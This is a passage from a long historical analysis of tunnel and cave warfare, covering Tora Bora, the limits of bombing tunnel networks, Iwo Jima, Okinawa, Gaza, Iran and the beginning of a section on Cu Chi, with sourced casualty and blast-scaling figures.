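Several people asked for more troops or proposed other tactics before bin Laden escaped. Henry Crumpton, who directed the CIA's campaign in Afghanistan, urged General Tommy Franks, the head of Central Command, to move more than 1,000 marines from their base near Kandahar. Gary Berntsen, the senior CIA paramilitary officer in the country, asked for 800 Army Rangers. The Delta Force commander at Tora Bora, a major who writes under the name Dalton Fury, proposed crossing the mountains from the Pakistani side to surprise bin Laden from behind. His superiors rejected both that plan and his next one, which was to drop mines on the passes so that aircraft could find the fighters who stopped there.

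The Democratic majority staff of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee concluded that Franks and Rumsfeld could have closed the exits with troops already in or near Afghanistan. Their report drew on a plan by the political scientist Peter Krause, in which about 500 soldiers would attack from the north and 1,500 would block the other three sides. On the measurements above, the blocking force would have one four-person post about every 240 metres. Krause himself is more guarded than the staff, and in *The Last Good Chance* (2008) he finds the difficulties far greater than most critics allowed. He still thinks the plan would probably have offered the best chance of getting bin Laden.

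Franks's main defence, which EBSCO's *Battle of Tora Bora (2001)* attributes to his memoirs, is that there was no definitive evidence that bin Laden was at Tora Bora. The evidence now looks strong. A CIA specialist who had studied bin Laden's voice for seven years recognised it on a captured radio, and bin Laden later described surviving the bombing. Air & Space Forces Magazine, which is more sympathetic to the commanders, reports that top officers still consider his presence only probable.

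But a cordon would have taken a week or more to assemble, so Franks's decision has to be judged on what he knew at the start of December. By then the CIA had tracked bin Laden towards the mountain, but the Delta Force team whose intercepts provided much of the best evidence was only just arriving. Franks also had other places to watch, above all Kandahar, which the Taliban government held until 7 December. His doubts were more reasonable at the time than they seem in hindsight. They still don't fully justify leaving the exits open, because hundreds of al-Qaeda fighters were at Tora Bora whether or not bin Laden was with them.

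The transport problem is harder to dismiss. Central Command estimated that moving 1,000 to 3,000 troops would take several hundred flights over a week or more, and it had few helicopters to evacuate the wounded. Lieutenant General Michael DeLong, Franks's deputy, told the Senate staff, "We didn't have the lift." A slow build-up would also have warned the defenders. Fury thought that bin Laden would have left sooner if he had heard that Americans were surrounding him. The Senate report calls for a small force that could arrive quickly and quietly, but its total of 2,000 to 3,000 troops is within the range that Central Command expected would take a week or more to move.

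Altitude was a serious obstacle too, but American forces partly overcame it in March 2002. In Operation Anaconda, they tried to surround al-Qaeda fighters in the Shahi Kot Valley, about 2,500 metres above sea level. Folse describes a plan for two rings, with Afghan militias in the outer one and American infantry along the eastern ridge. Helicopters landed troops in the mountains, but thin air and long distances forced pilots to carry lighter loads. A blizzard delayed the operation, and only some of the infantry landed on the first day. Al-Qaeda fighters shot down two large helicopters on one peak and brought in reinforcements along a trail at the valley's southern end. An unknown number escaped. Conventional troops could get into such terrain, but they couldn't seal it off completely, even with more helicopters in the country than in December.

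Commanders also feared that American troops would turn Afghans against them. DeLong said that tribes hostile to outsiders controlled the area, and that Washington wanted Hamid Karzai installed as interim leader before U.S. forces fought there. An insurgency came anyway, as Kerry's *Tora Bora* points out, although nobody can say whether more troops would have made it worse. The fear also undermines the plan Franks adopted, because if local people sympathised with bin Laden enough to fight Americans for him, they were poor candidates to guard his escape routes.

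Peter Feaver, an American political scientist, offers a different defence in RealClearWorld's *Tora Bora, Ctd* (2009). He argues that the small, fast campaign trapped bin Laden at Tora Bora in the first place. He may be right about October and November, but the marines had reached their base near Kandahar by the end of November, so sending them to Tora Bora would not have required a slower war.

Overall, the critics have the better case that the United States should have tried to block the passes. Bin Laden's party met no resistance on the way to Pakistan, so even 1,000 marines on the most likely routes would have made the journey riskier. But Anaconda gives little reason to think they would probably have caught him.

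### Guards with other loyalties

On the southern side, Pakistan put about 4,000 regular soldiers along the border, more than O'Hanlon thought the Americans would need, and its paramilitary Frontier Corps was also supposed to block the routes. But O'Hanlon found that the soldiers were not always committed to the task and that there were too few well-equipped troops to keep fighters from going around them. Pakistan saw India as its main enemy, and Folse writes that it moved troops away from the Afghan border to face India. DeLong called the Frontier Corps ill-equipped and said that bin Laden had given money to people in the area for years.

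The Afghan militias had their own reasons not to press too hard. Ali and Zaman were competing for control of the province, and they would still have to live there after the Americans left. Some villagers took money from both sides, supplying food to al-Qaeda while the CIA paid them to carry small GPS devices and press a button wherever they saw fighters or weapons. The devices worked well for finding targets, because the Americans could check a position before paying or bombing. They had no similar way to check that a guard on a remote pass had stayed awake, or that he had turned back a group that offered him money.

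A besieger therefore has to guard the routes that the defenders can use, and assign the most important ones to guards who want the siege to succeed. Where it must rely on other guards, it can mix its own soldiers among them or watch the same routes with aircraft. Recent reports of fighters escaping from Rafah, in Gaza, suggest that even a modern army with drones overhead has trouble closing every route.

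The same problem arose around a single building in December 2001, when nine wounded al-Qaeda fighters took over part of the second floor of Mirwais Hospital in Kandahar. Afghan troops with American advisers surrounded the building and had far fewer exits to watch than the forces at Tora Bora. The siege still lasted nearly two months, partly because a few hospital staff smuggled in food and water.

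## Why bombing rarely destroys a tunnel network

Bombing has killed people underground and blocked many entrances, but it has rarely put a whole tunnel network out of use for long, though attackers have often hoped it would spare them a siege. At Tora Bora, hundreds of fighters walked out despite weeks of bombing. A blast weakens quickly as it travels through the ground, and most of a long network is far from any given bomb.

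### Craters and ground shock

An explosion near the surface leaves a crater, destroying any tunnel inside it and usually breaking up the ground just below. Farther down, the main danger is ground shock, a pressure wave that travels through soil or rock. Because a tunnel wall has only air behind it, the wave may break off slabs of rock and throw them inwards, and a stronger wave crushes the tunnel.

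A bomb's shock wave weakens as it spreads through more ground and loses energy crushing it. A bomb that explodes on the surface also loses most of its energy to the air. The National Research Council's *Effects of Nuclear Earth-Penetrator and Other Weapons* (2005), a study for the US Defense Department, calculates that a 300-kiloton nuclear weapon buried only three metres down shakes the ground about as hard as a six-megaton weapon on the surface. Conventional "bunker busters" use the same effect, with strong, narrow cases that let them burrow before they explode. But they can burrow only so far, and the shock has to travel the rest of the way to the tunnel.

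Adding explosive extends that reach slowly. Twice the explosive can stress about twice the volume of ground to a given level, but a sphere with twice the volume is only 26 per cent wider. Engineers write the rule as R = k × W^(1/3), where R is the distance at which a given level of damage occurs, W is the amount of explosive, and k depends on the ground and the strength of the tunnel. If a bomb can collapse a certain gallery from 10 metres away, the rule gives these distances for larger bombs:

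| Explosive, compared with the first bomb | Distance at which the gallery collapses |
|---|---|
| The same | 10 metres |
| 2 times | 12.6 metres |
| 8 times | 20 metres |
| 27 times | 30 metres |

According to the National Research Council, a 300-kiloton nuclear weapon exploding on the surface of granite produces a pressure of one kilobar, roughly 1,000 times atmospheric pressure, down to 125 metres. A one-megaton weapon has 3.33 times the energy. The cube root of 3.33 is 1.49, so the same pressure should reach about 1.49 times as deep, which matches the council's figure of 186 metres. Crater depth grows in the same way. Merritt, in *Nuclear Weapons Effects and Results of Previous Tests*, puts the crater from one megaton in hard rock at 100 to 120 feet (30 to 37 metres) deep, and says a crater three times as deep would take 27 megatons.

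These calculations are rougher than they look. An attacker seldom knows the rock well, and the National Research Council warns that estimates of the pressure at depth may be wrong by a factor of two. Damage also depends on the tunnel's orientation and width. A shock travelling along a tunnel does less harm than one that hits it from the side, and narrow tunnels survive better than wide ones. In American nuclear tests in granite, every structure in an excavation at least five metres wide collapsed, while some in narrower excavations held.

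A tunnel can survive close to a large explosion if little of the energy enters the rock. *Dynamic Response and Tunnel Damage from Explosion Loading* (Zhou, 2002) describes a test in which Singaporean and Swedish engineers set off 10 tonnes of TNT in an underground chamber. A second tunnel ran alongside, behind about 13 metres of hard rock. Its walls showed no visible damage and its lights still worked. Because air surrounded the TNT, less energy entered the rock, and the tunnel wall moved at 0.9 to 1.7 metres per second, about the speed at which fresh rock starts to break. Zhou's formula gives nearly 11 metres per second for the same charge packed against the rock, which would probably have wrecked the tunnel. The test is therefore less reassuring about bombs that burrow into the rock before exploding.

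### Bends, doors and spare exits

A bomb that explodes inside a tunnel is much more dangerous to the people in it than one that explodes in the surrounding earth. In the open, blast spreads in every direction and soon weakens, but a straight tunnel confines it, so it can kill people far from the explosion. Bends, side chambers and blast doors weaken the blast, so people several bends away can survive an explosion that kills everyone before the first bend.

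Doors are especially important where the defenders keep explosives. Noon Post, writing about Iran's underground missile bases, notes that one bomb that gets through could set off a chain of explosions among missiles stored in long connected tunnels without blast-resistant partitions.

Spare exits also limit the damage. If a gallery has one way out, a single hit can trap everyone inside. If it has five, and a raid has an even chance of closing each one, the chance that all five close is about 3 per cent. Merritt doubted that this would protect a base from a large nuclear arsenal, because every exit has to come up near the surface, where an accurate weapon can put it inside the crater, and the attacker would have enough weapons to target each one. An air force with ordinary bombs may also have enough to target every exit, if it can find them, but the defenders can dig out an entrance buried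 by ordinary bombs much sooner than one hit by a nuclear weapon.

### How many hits a network would need

The tunnels under Gaza reportedly total about 600 kilometres. If each hit closes 15 metres of tunnel, destroying the whole network would take 40,000 hits, or 80,000 bombs if half of them miss.

An attacker could try to cut the network into pieces instead. If three galleries meet at every junction and the junctions average 500 metres apart, the network has 1,200 galleries and 800 junctions. One accurate hit on each junction would separate every gallery from its neighbours, using 2 per cent of the bombs needed to destroy the network's whole length.

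But the attacker would need a very accurate map. A bomb that closes 15 metres of gallery reaches about 7.5 metres in each direction. A slightly wrong compass bearing can cause a mapping error of nine metres, which is enough for the bomb to miss the junction. The National Research Council assumed in its calculations that the attacker knew a target's location and layout perfectly, but said this was unlikely to be true for the vast majority of real targets.

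Even 800 perfect hits would not trap the defenders. If the reported total of 5,700 shafts is right, each isolated gallery would still have an average of nearly five ways to the surface. The defenders could also dig around the damage. At the reported pre-war rate of 6 to 11 metres a day, a Hamas crew could dig a 25-metre bypass in two to four days, and 100 crews could reconnect all 800 junctions in about three to five weeks. Cutting junctions may still be worthwhile just before a ground attack, because it forces the defenders to fight in separate groups.

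### The bombardment of Iwo Jima

Iwo Jima, a Japanese volcanic island of about 21 square kilometres, was a good test of what bombardment could do because the civilians had left, the Americans controlled the surrounding sea and air, and the garrison had nowhere to go. American aircraft began raiding the island in the summer of 1944 and bombed it almost daily from 8 December. By the landing in February 1945, they had dropped roughly 6,000 tons of bombs, or nearly 300 tons per square kilometre. Warships had also shelled the island several times.

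The marines asked for ten more days of naval bombardment before they landed. The navy gave them three, from 16 to 18 February, because its commanders worried about ammunition and wanted the landing to come soon after carrier raids on Japan. Rain and low cloud made targets hard to see for part of that time.

The ships did best against guns they could see. On 17 February, small gunboats approached the beaches to cover a team of frogmen. Japanese gunners apparently took this for the landing and opened fire from batteries they had kept hidden. They hit all 12 gunboats but gave away their positions, and the American ships spent the next day destroying many of the batteries.

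Most of the garrison of about 21,000 was underground and survived. Its commander, Lieutenant General Tadamichi Kuribayashi, had his headquarters about 20 metres down. Many guns and mortars inland were also intact, and the defenders opened fire when the marines had crowded onto the beaches on 19 February. The Americans had about 2,400 casualties that day.

Marine officers argued that the full ten days of naval bombardment would have saved many lives. They were probably right about the beaches, where the ships were still finding and destroying guns when the shelling ended. There is less reason to think a longer bombardment would have broken the defences inland. During the ten weeks of daily bombing, aerial photographs showed the number of fortified positions increasing, because the Japanese kept digging.

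### The villagers of Vinh Moc

The villagers of Vinh Moc, on the North Vietnamese coast, also dug deeper as the bombing went on. American commanders believed the villagers were supplying a garrison on the nearby island of Con Co, which fired on American bombers. They bombed the area heavily to drive the villagers out. The villagers first moved about 10 metres underground. According to the usual account, the Americans then used bombs that could penetrate to that depth, and the villagers dug down to 30 metres.

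Tripling the depth from 10 metres to 30 meant that a bomb on the surface would need about 27 times as much explosive to have the same effect. A bomb that burrowed 10 metres would still be 20 metres above a tunnel at that depth. The finished network was nearly two kilometres long, with wells, kitchens and a maternity room on three levels. Thirteen entrances opened onto the hills and the sea. About 60 families lived there until early 1972, and as many as 17 children were born underground.

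The digging reportedly took 18,000 days of labour, or about nine days per metre. American forces dropped more than 9,000 tons of bombs on the area, or about half a ton for each day of labour, although they did not aim all of them at the tunnels.

No villager is said to have died in the Vinh Moc tunnels. The only bomb to hit them directly failed to explode, and the villagers used the hole as a ventilation shaft. Had it exploded, it might have killed people, so Vinh Moc is better evidence that deep tunnels are hard to hit than that they can withstand a hit. Depth also protects people only while they stay below. Shallower networks fared worse, and B-52 raids damaged the one around Cu Chi, near Saigon.

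### Israel's strike on the Gaza tunnels in 2021

In May 2021, Israel tried to wreck much of Hamas's tunnel network from the air during eleven days of fighting. The largest raid came on the night of 13 to 14 May, when, according to the Israeli military, 160 aircraft dropped about 450 bombs on 150 targets in northern Gaza. No ground troops went in to inspect the results.

Israel said at the time that it had destroyed more than 100 kilometres of tunnel. Yahya Sinwar, the Hamas leader in Gaza, claimed after the fighting that Israel had damaged only about 15 kilometres, or 3 per cent of a network some 500 kilometres long. Nobody has independently verified either claim, as The Media Line points out. Israel and Sinwar had opposing interests in how successful the operation appeared.

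At 15 metres per hit, closing 100 kilometres would take almost 6,700 accurate hits, and the 450 bombs of the largest raid would have closed less than seven kilometres. Israel's figure is more plausible if it counted the full length of routes that bombs had cut in a few places. Hamas could have reopened such routes or dug around the blocked sections. Guy Aviad, an Israeli military historian, told The Media Line that the war that began in 2023 proved how far Israel had been from the result it claimed. Hamas had more than two years to rebuild before that war, so we can't work out exactly how much the bombs destroyed from the tunnels that Israeli troops found later. Even so, the network that Israel said it had crippled supported a long war.

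The bombing also endangered people who lived above the tunnels. On 16 May 2021, bombs aimed at tunnels under a street in Gaza City brought down apartment buildings and killed more than 40 people. The Israeli military said the collapse of the tunnels had undermined the buildings' foundations.

### Strikes on leaders underground

Bombing works much better when the target is a person in a known room, because the attacker has to hit only one place and doesn't have to destroy the tunnels around it. On 13 May 2025, Israeli aircraft struck the grounds of the European Hospital in Khan Younis, in southern Gaza. The Israeli military says the strike killed Mohammed Sinwar, Yahya's brother and the head of Hamas's armed wing, in a command centre under the hospital. In a statement reported in JNS's *IDF* (2026), it says Mohammad Sabaneh, who commanded the Rafah Brigade, died there too. Gaza's civil defence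 agency counted 28 dead.

In an even heavier attack in September 2024, Israeli aircraft dropped about 80 bombs on an underground headquarters in the southern suburbs of Beirut, killing Hassan Nasrallah, the leader of Hezbollah. Repeated hits on the same small area can break through cover that would stop a single bomb, but this takes so many bombs that an attacker can do it to only a few rooms.

The attacker must also know who is inside. In February 1991, the United States bombed a concrete shelter in the Amiriyah district of Baghdad, believing it was a military command post. Two bombs hit their target, went through the roof and killed more than 400 civilians.

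Shallow concrete bunkers did so badly in that war that governments began to build deeper. U.S. defence officials said in Air & Space Forces Magazine in 1997 that American forces had been good at destroying such bunkers, and that other countries had since moved their most important facilities into mountains. By 2005, some of these facilities were more than 300 metres deep in rock, according to the National Research Council.

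A successful strike on a leader leaves most of the network as it was, and the organisation may find a replacement. Mohammed Sinwar, for example, took over after Israel killed earlier commanders. The strike can still disrupt the defenders for a while, especially if few other people know their plans or tunnel layout.

### Functional defeat and the bulldozer

When a site is too deep to destroy, an attacker can try to make it unusable, which is called functional defeat, by blocking its entrances or cutting off its air, power or communications. These have to connect to the surface somewhere, so they are easier to find and hit than the rooms below. The method works better against missile launchers, which need a wide exit, and factories, which need a lot of power and cooling, than against a group of fighters, who can manage with a hole big enough to crawl through.

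In June 2025, the United States attacked Fordo, an Iranian plant for enriching uranium inside a mountain. Satellite images showed six deep holes. David Albright, an American nuclear analyst, said in OPB's *Satellites show damage to Iran’s nuclear program* (2025) that he believed the bombs were meant to hit the ventilation system as well as the main hall. Images from the days before the attack showed trucks at Fordo and at Isfahan, another nuclear site, where they seemed to be filling the tunnel entrances with earth. A blocked entrance can help the defender because it keeps blast out, and he can reopen it later if the attacker doesn't stop him. Albright and another analyst thought the strikes might have missed Iran's stocks of uranium.

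The United States and Israel used the method on a far larger scale after they went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026. Iran kept many of its missiles and launchers in tunnels under mountains, and the attackers bombed the entrances to trap them. CNN examined images of 27 bases with a total of 107 tunnels. According to The Statesman's *Geology as warfare*, CNN found that bombs had struck 77 per cent of the visible entrances, but that construction machines began arriving at bombed sites within 48 hours.

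While it lasted, the campaign greatly reduced Iran's missile fire but never stopped it. Digging was dangerous because aircraft often bombed the machines, and launchers that got out were exposed. To Vima's *Iran’s Underground Missile Cities Have Become One of Its Biggest Vulnerabilities* describes a satellite image, taken three days into the war, that shows several wrecked launchers and a missile leaking fuel in a canyon near Shiraz. A fixed base has known exits, and an attacker who can keep aircraft over them may destroy whatever comes out.

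The attackers could not keep up that pressure after the ceasefire in April. Kurdistan 24's *Iran Digging for Buried Missile Launchers* reports that American intelligence assessments suggest about half of Iran's launchers may have survived, although U.S. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the missile programme "functionally destroyed". Images from 10 April already showed a loader clearing rubble from an entrance near Khomeyn. The Jerusalem Post reports that within weeks Iran had dug out two bombed entrances near Kangavar, in the west, and paved the damaged road.

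By late May, a little over seven weeks into the ceasefire, Iran had used ordinary bulldozers and dump trucks to reopen 50 of 69 bombed entrances at 18 missile bases, according to CNN findings reported in GDN Online. Experts thought about 1,000 missiles remained in the tunnels. An open entrance doesn't prove that a base is fully working again, since its crews, launchers or power supply may still be missing. But Iran had reopened the entrances for far less money than its enemies had spent blocking them.

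Bombing can even reopen an entrance it has buried. At Zhawar, a rebel base in Afghanistan, an air strike in 1986 buried a cave entrance with fighters inside, and a later strike blew the entrance open again.

Functional defeat therefore works best when the attacker needs a site closed for only a few days or weeks, or can send troops to hold the ground above before the defenders dig themselves out. In Iran, no such troops were there to stop the digging. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Satellite Images Reveal New Construction Near Iran Missile Sites* (2026) reports that in November 2026, analysts who studied new satellite pictures for the BBC saw digging and new buildings near at least two major missile sites.

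## Clearing caves one by one: Iwo Jima and Okinawa, 1945

On Iwo Jima and Okinawa, American infantry took the ground above the tunnels after bombing and shelling, so the defenders had little chance to dig themselves out. Soldiers and marines attacked the caves one at a time with tanks, flamethrowers and explosives, then closed the entrances. They captured both islands this way, but it took five weeks on Iwo Jima and nearly twelve on Okinawa, and American losses were among the worst of the Pacific war.

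### Kuribayashi's plan for Iwo Jima

Japanese doctrine was to stop a landing at the water's edge. Kuribayashi, who took command of Iwo Jima in June 1944, thought this was hopeless because American ships and aircraft would destroy anything he built on the beaches. The navy insisted on beach defences anyway, so he built a few pillboxes, and the bombardment destroyed them. He placed most of his guns and men inland, in Mount Suribachi at the southern tip and in the high ground to the north. He ordered his gunners to hold their fire during the bombardment and until the Americans had advanced about 500 metres.

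Mining engineers came from Japan to plan the tunnels, and a quarter of the garrison dug them. The volcanic rock was soft enough to cut with hand tools, but the heat underground reached 30 to 50°C, and sulphur fumes forced the men to wear gas masks. Some crews had to be replaced after five minutes. Kuribayashi wanted about 27 kilometres of tunnel, enough to link all the main positions, and his men reportedly finished 18 before the landing. They never completed the link between the north and Mount Suribachi. The marines cut the mountain off on the first day (Bartley, 1954, *Iwo Jima*), and its defenders had to fight alone.

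Guns in each cave covered the approaches to the next, so a squad attacking one opening might come under fire from two or three others. Kuribayashi's final plan ruled out large counterattacks, withdrawals and the massed suicidal charges that had quickly used up other Japanese garrisons. Each group was to stay in its position and kill as many Americans as it could before it died.

American planners expected a short battle. Admiral Ernest King, the head of the navy, assumed he could reuse the three marine divisions from Iwo Jima on Okinawa, where the landing was originally due only forty days later. The fighting on Iwo Jima lasted 36 days, from 19 February to 26 March. According to *Closing In*, a Marine Corps history of the battle, the leaders on both sides knew by 4 March who would win. The Americans had 11,000 more casualties in the 22 days that followed, nearly half their total for the battle.

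Headley, writing for the Warfare History Network, puts American losses at 6,821 killed and 17,000 wounded, though other counts put the wounded above 19,000. By either count, American casualties outnumbered the Japanese on the island. Nearly all the defenders died, and Headley counts 216 prisoners, about one in every hundred men in the garrison.

### How the Japanese dug in on Okinawa

Okinawa is much larger than Iwo Jima, about 60 miles (97 kilometres) long, but the Japanese 32nd Army put most of its 100,000 men in the southern hills. *Japan's Battle of Okinawa, April-June 1945* (Huber, 1990), a study based on Japanese records, puts the length of their tunnels at 60 miles, or about a metre per man. The Americans landed farther north on 1 April, met no resistance on the beaches and reached the main defensive line after eight days.

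A typical fighting cave was a gallery about 1.4 metres high and 1.1 metres wide, dug straight through a hill from the back. A small room at the front held a machine gun and had an opening that might be only 20 centimetres across. Many of these openings faced the far side of the next ridge, which American gunners and tank crews could not see. Infantry who crossed the crest of that ridge were in full view of the caves and out of sight of their own supporting guns. In the first days, they crossed in large groups and the machine guns cut them down.

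Each Japanese battalion dug its own caves and planned its own fields of fire, with little coordination above that level. This left gaps between battalions where the guns did not overlap. Few tunnels or covered trenches joined one battalion's caves to another's, so in daylight the Japanese couldn't send large reserves to a hill under attack or pull its defenders out safely. American soldiers soon learned to slip through the gaps in small groups and attack the caves from the side.

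### The clearing drill

The attack on a cave usually began with artillery or mortars. The shells rarely hurt anyone inside, but they forced the riflemen guarding the cave from nearby foxholes to retreat into it. Early in the battle, Japanese companies left only two or three lookouts outside during a bombardment. The Americans rushed forward as soon as the shelling stopped, reached the entrances first and trapped whole companies underground. The Japanese then raised the number of lookouts to ten or twelve. Even after the shelling stopped, they had room to deploy only about a third of a unit outside, so the rest still risked being trapped.

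Tanks and infantry then advanced together. The tanks fired at the cave openings to keep the gunners back, while the infantry protected the tanks from Japanese soldiers carrying explosives. Huber thinks the battle might have become a stalemate without tanks. But *Special Technical Intelligence Bulletin 10*, an American wartime document, cites an observer on Okinawa who found that cave entrances were often 25 to 50 feet (8 to 15 metres) above the surrounding ground, in terrain too rough for tanks. Men had to carry flamethrowers and explosives up to these caves by hand, and defenders rushed from hidden positions to attack them.

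This approach was the deadly part. A few Americans would get past the line of fire with only the weapons they could carry, and Japanese infantry would charge before they could dig in. The two sides were too close together for the attackers or their supporting artillery to use heavy shells safely. Huber describes high losses in these small fights, and the Americans often had to send men forward several times before a group managed to stay.

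Once the attackers were beside or above a cave's opening, the people inside could not see or shoot at them. The best position was the top of the hill, from which one man with a machine gun could often cover every exit, because the builders had put all the exits on the slopes below.

The Americans then used flame to kill the defenders or drive them back from the opening, and explosives to close it. Lieutenant General Simon Bolivar Buckner, who commanded the American ground forces, called this "blowtorch and corkscrew". According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the blowtorch was the flamethrower and the corkscrew was the explosive charge. Over five days in June, tanks fitted with flamethrowers used more than 37,000 gallons (140,000 litres) of burning fuel on caves and rocks in the far south.

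Finally, the attackers had to close or guard the other exits before dark. In an intelligence summary by the Sixth Marine Division (1945), a captured Japanese officer said that the Americans often placed their explosives badly and widened the hole. They also missed exits. Either mistake let surviving defenders come out at night to attack from behind or return to their own lines. If a cave has five exits and the attackers have a 90 per cent chance of finding each one, they will find all five only 59 per cent of the time. On a hill with 20 such caves, about eight would still have at least one exit the attackers had missed.

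All this was slow. By the end of April, the Americans had twice as many men as the Japanese and ten times the firepower, but they were advancing only about 100 yards (90 metres) a day. Huber's casualty figures don't separate the steps of an attack, but they do show how losses changed as each division gained experience:

| Division | First two weeks of full fighting | Average weekly casualties in those weeks | Average weekly casualties later |
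|---|---|---|---|
| 7th Infantry | 9–21 April | 695 | 558 |
| 96th Infantry | 9–21 April | 1,074 | 575 |
| 77th Infantry | 29 April–12 May | 905 | 631 |
| 1st Marine | 29 April–12 May | 1,559 | 679 |
| 6th Marine | 6–19 May | 1,220 | 880 |

Huber attributes the early losses to the time each division took to learn how to fight the caves. That is probably part of the explanation, and it fits the 7th Infantry Division, which had already learned some caution on Leyte, in the Philippines, and whose losses fell the least. But the defenders also weakened over time, which would have reduced losses even if the Americans had learned nothing. The two marine divisions entered the southern battle weeks after the first army divisions and still lost more men at the start. Either the lessons did not pass easily between divisions, or the marines faced harder ground. Part of the 6th Marine Division's line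 ran into Sugar Loaf, one of the most strongly defended hills on the island.

### The headquarters under Shuri and the retreat in May

The main Japanese defences ran across Okinawa in front of the old castle town of Shuri. The 32nd Army's headquarters was in tunnels under the town, with passages about 1.5 metres by 1.8 metres and electric lights that burned day and night. American shelling could not destroy the headquarters but made it much less useful. Shells kept cutting the telephone wires, and messengers could move only after dark. The staff therefore worked out during the night what had happened that day and finished their orders just before dawn. An infantry unit that asked for artillery support usually waited about six hours, by which time the target had often moved.

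Life in the tunnels also put the staff under strain. Shells killed sentries at the entrances, and the ventilation shaft sucked in smoke that sent everyone running for gas masks. At a meeting on 29 April, Lieutenant General Isamu Cho, the chief of staff, argued for a large attack to escape a slow defeat. Colonel Hiromichi Yahara, the senior operations officer, objected that a successful attack usually needed three times the enemy's strength, and the Japanese had much less. The others sided with Cho. On 4 May, thousands of soldiers left the caves that had protected them and attacked in the open. The attack failed with heavy losses, and the army returned to the defence Yahara had wanted.

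By late May, the Americans were closing in on Shuri from both sides, and the Japanese decided to retreat to another set of prepared caves in the far south. Nearly a foot (30 centimetres) of rain fell in the last ten days of the month, hiding the retreat and turning the roads to mud. Huber's maps show the first division starting to leave on 25 May and the last troops following on 4 June. *The Final Campaign*, a Marine Corps history, calls the marines' capture of the castle at the end of May "a hollow victory", since most of the army had already gone.

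Like the attackers at Tora Bora, the Americans had pushed hard from one side and left a way out on the other. The consequences were less serious because the American navy controlled the sea around Okinawa, so the Japanese 32nd Army could not escape the island. The retreat gave the army about three more weeks of organised fighting, until 22 June, and brought the battle into an area crowded with Okinawan civilians, many of whom were sheltering in caves.

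### The Sphinx trials

The US Army expected to meet the same kind of defences in Japan itself and wanted a better way to attack them. In the summer of 1945, it ran secret trials called Sphinx at Camp Hood, Texas. German prisoners of war dug a copy of the stronghold that a reinforced Japanese regiment might build, with more than 3,000 positions and 35 large caves. About 3,500 American troops then tested ways of finding and attacking the positions, first one at a time and then in combination (Bigelow, 2023, *Project Sphinx Tests Methods to Reduce Enemy Defenses (20-21 JUL 1945)*).

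Finding them was difficult even in Texas. Specialists studying aerial photographs identified many of the caves and larger strongpoints but less than 15 per cent of the smaller positions for mortars, machine guns and anti-tank guns. If nearly all of the 3,000 positions were small, the specialists missed more than 2,500. The final report called for a long search by every available means, including foot patrols. It still recommended giving platoon leaders marked photographs to study before an attack.

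The army also compared weapons. Tank destroyers, lightly armoured vehicles with powerful guns, could hit a small cave opening directly, and their 90-millimetre gun broke up entrances better than the 76-millimetre one. Before the trials, airmen, artillerymen and engineers had each believed their own methods could strip the vegetation from a hillside and expose the caves, but several of them learned the limits of those methods during the tests. In related trials in Utah, bombers had trouble hitting cave entrances. According to Chicago Boyz's *History Friday*, a blog post about the official film of those tests, a B-29 dropped very large bombs on a series of cave targets and missed every time.

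In the last phase, from 22 to 24 July, the troops at Camp Hood combined their weapons in a single attack. The observers concluded that this worked best, because the heavy weapons could destroy the openings one after another while the infantry moved up with little exposure. The army turned the results into a training circular in August.

The conclusion agrees with what soldiers on Okinawa had already worked out, but the trials add only modest support for it. Nobody in the caves shot back or came out at night through a missed exit, so the trials could not measure how many lives the method would save. The Tank Destroyer Center, which hosted the trials, also had an interest in the result, because its crews had few enemy tanks left to fight after Germany's defeat and needed another job. Japan surrendered shortly after the circular appeared, so the army never tried the finished method in an invasion.

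### Why clearing worked and what it cost

Clearing caves worked better than bombardment because the attackers stayed above the caves they had closed, and each captured hill gave them a better view of the next one. They could start without a map of the whole network because they could find many of the openings as they advanced, though often only when someone fired from one.

The Americans could also concentrate on a few caves at a time, while most of the Japanese were in other hills or waiting underground for room to shoot. The officer captured by the Sixth Marine Division considered this lack of room the system's main weakness.

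The defenders could not replace what they used, either. Japanese artillery on Okinawa began with about 1,000 shells per gun, and its commander limited each gun to 50 a day. At that rate the shells would have lasted 20 days, and to last all 83 days of the battle, each gun could have averaged only 12 a day. Crews often fired a few rounds and pulled the gun back into its cave, partly to save ammunition and partly to avoid American fire. A garrison with a supply route could have kept up a much heavier barrage on the infantry outside the caves.

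Shortages alone did not defeat the garrisons, however. Kuribayashi had stored enough food for about 75 days, more than twice as long as the battle lasted. Water was a more serious problem, and HistoryNet reports that his men were on half-rations for weeks before the landing. If the Americans had surrounded Iwo Jima and waited for the food to run out, the siege would have lasted at least until early May, and probably longer if the Japanese had cut their rations. The Americans had already bypassed large Japanese garrisons at Rabaul and Truk, which remained cut off until the end of the war. They assaulted Iwo Jima because they wanted its airfields quickly.

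Most defenders refused to surrender, which made the caves harder to clear and led to more American deaths. A trapped group that gives up can save the attackers the work of burning or sealing its cave and may tell them where the other exits are. On Okinawa, the Americans took more than 7,000 prisoners, far more than on Iwo Jima but still a small share of the garrison. More than 7,000 American soldiers and marines died in the land battle. Sealing a cave let the infantry move on without killing everyone inside, but they couldn't be sure who was still alive behind the rubble. A few Japanese soldiers hid in bypassed caves for months and came out only after Japan had surrendered.

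## Sending soldiers into the tunnels: Cu Chi, 1966 to 1970

On Okinawa, the Americans kept each hill after closing its caves. Twenty years later, in South Vietnam, they faced a network of tunnels in Cu Chi, a farming district about 20 miles (32 kilometres) northwest of Saigon. Volunteers crawled through the tunnels with pistols and torches, and the troops blew up what they could. But they usually moved on within three weeks, and the Viet Cong came back. The network was still in use when communist forces attacked cities across the country in the Tet Offensive of early 1968.

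### The tunnels and the base beside them

Guerrillas started the network during the war against French colonial rule, and the Viet Cong extended it. Dvorznak, writing for a veterans' organisation, says the clay around Cu Chi hardens like concrete when exposed to air, so the diggers needed little timber.

Most passages were less than a metre wide and about a metre high, and a large soldier could get stuck in them. Accounts usually describe three levels, the deepest about 10 metres down. Trapdoors joined the levels, and a newcomer could crawl over one without noticing. In some places, the diggers made a U-shaped dip and filled it with water. A person could duck through this water seal, but it blocked gas, just as the water in the bend under a sink blocks smells from the drain. Narrow shafts brought in fresh air.

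Estimates of the tunnels' total length vary. Kirkus Reviews' *THE TUNNELS OF CU CHI*, a review of the best-known book on the subject, gives 200 miles (320 kilometres) of passages, with meeting rooms, dormitories and operating theatres. The Vietnamese government says it has preserved 75 miles (121 kilometres). Many fighters stayed below by day and came out at night to find food, tend crops or attack. A captured Viet Cong report suggested that half the men in a unit might have malaria at any time.

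In 1966, the US Army built one of its largest bases in Vietnam at Cu Chi and stationed the 25th Infantry Division there. Soldiers later found branches of the tunnel network under the base.

### Operation Crimp, January 1966

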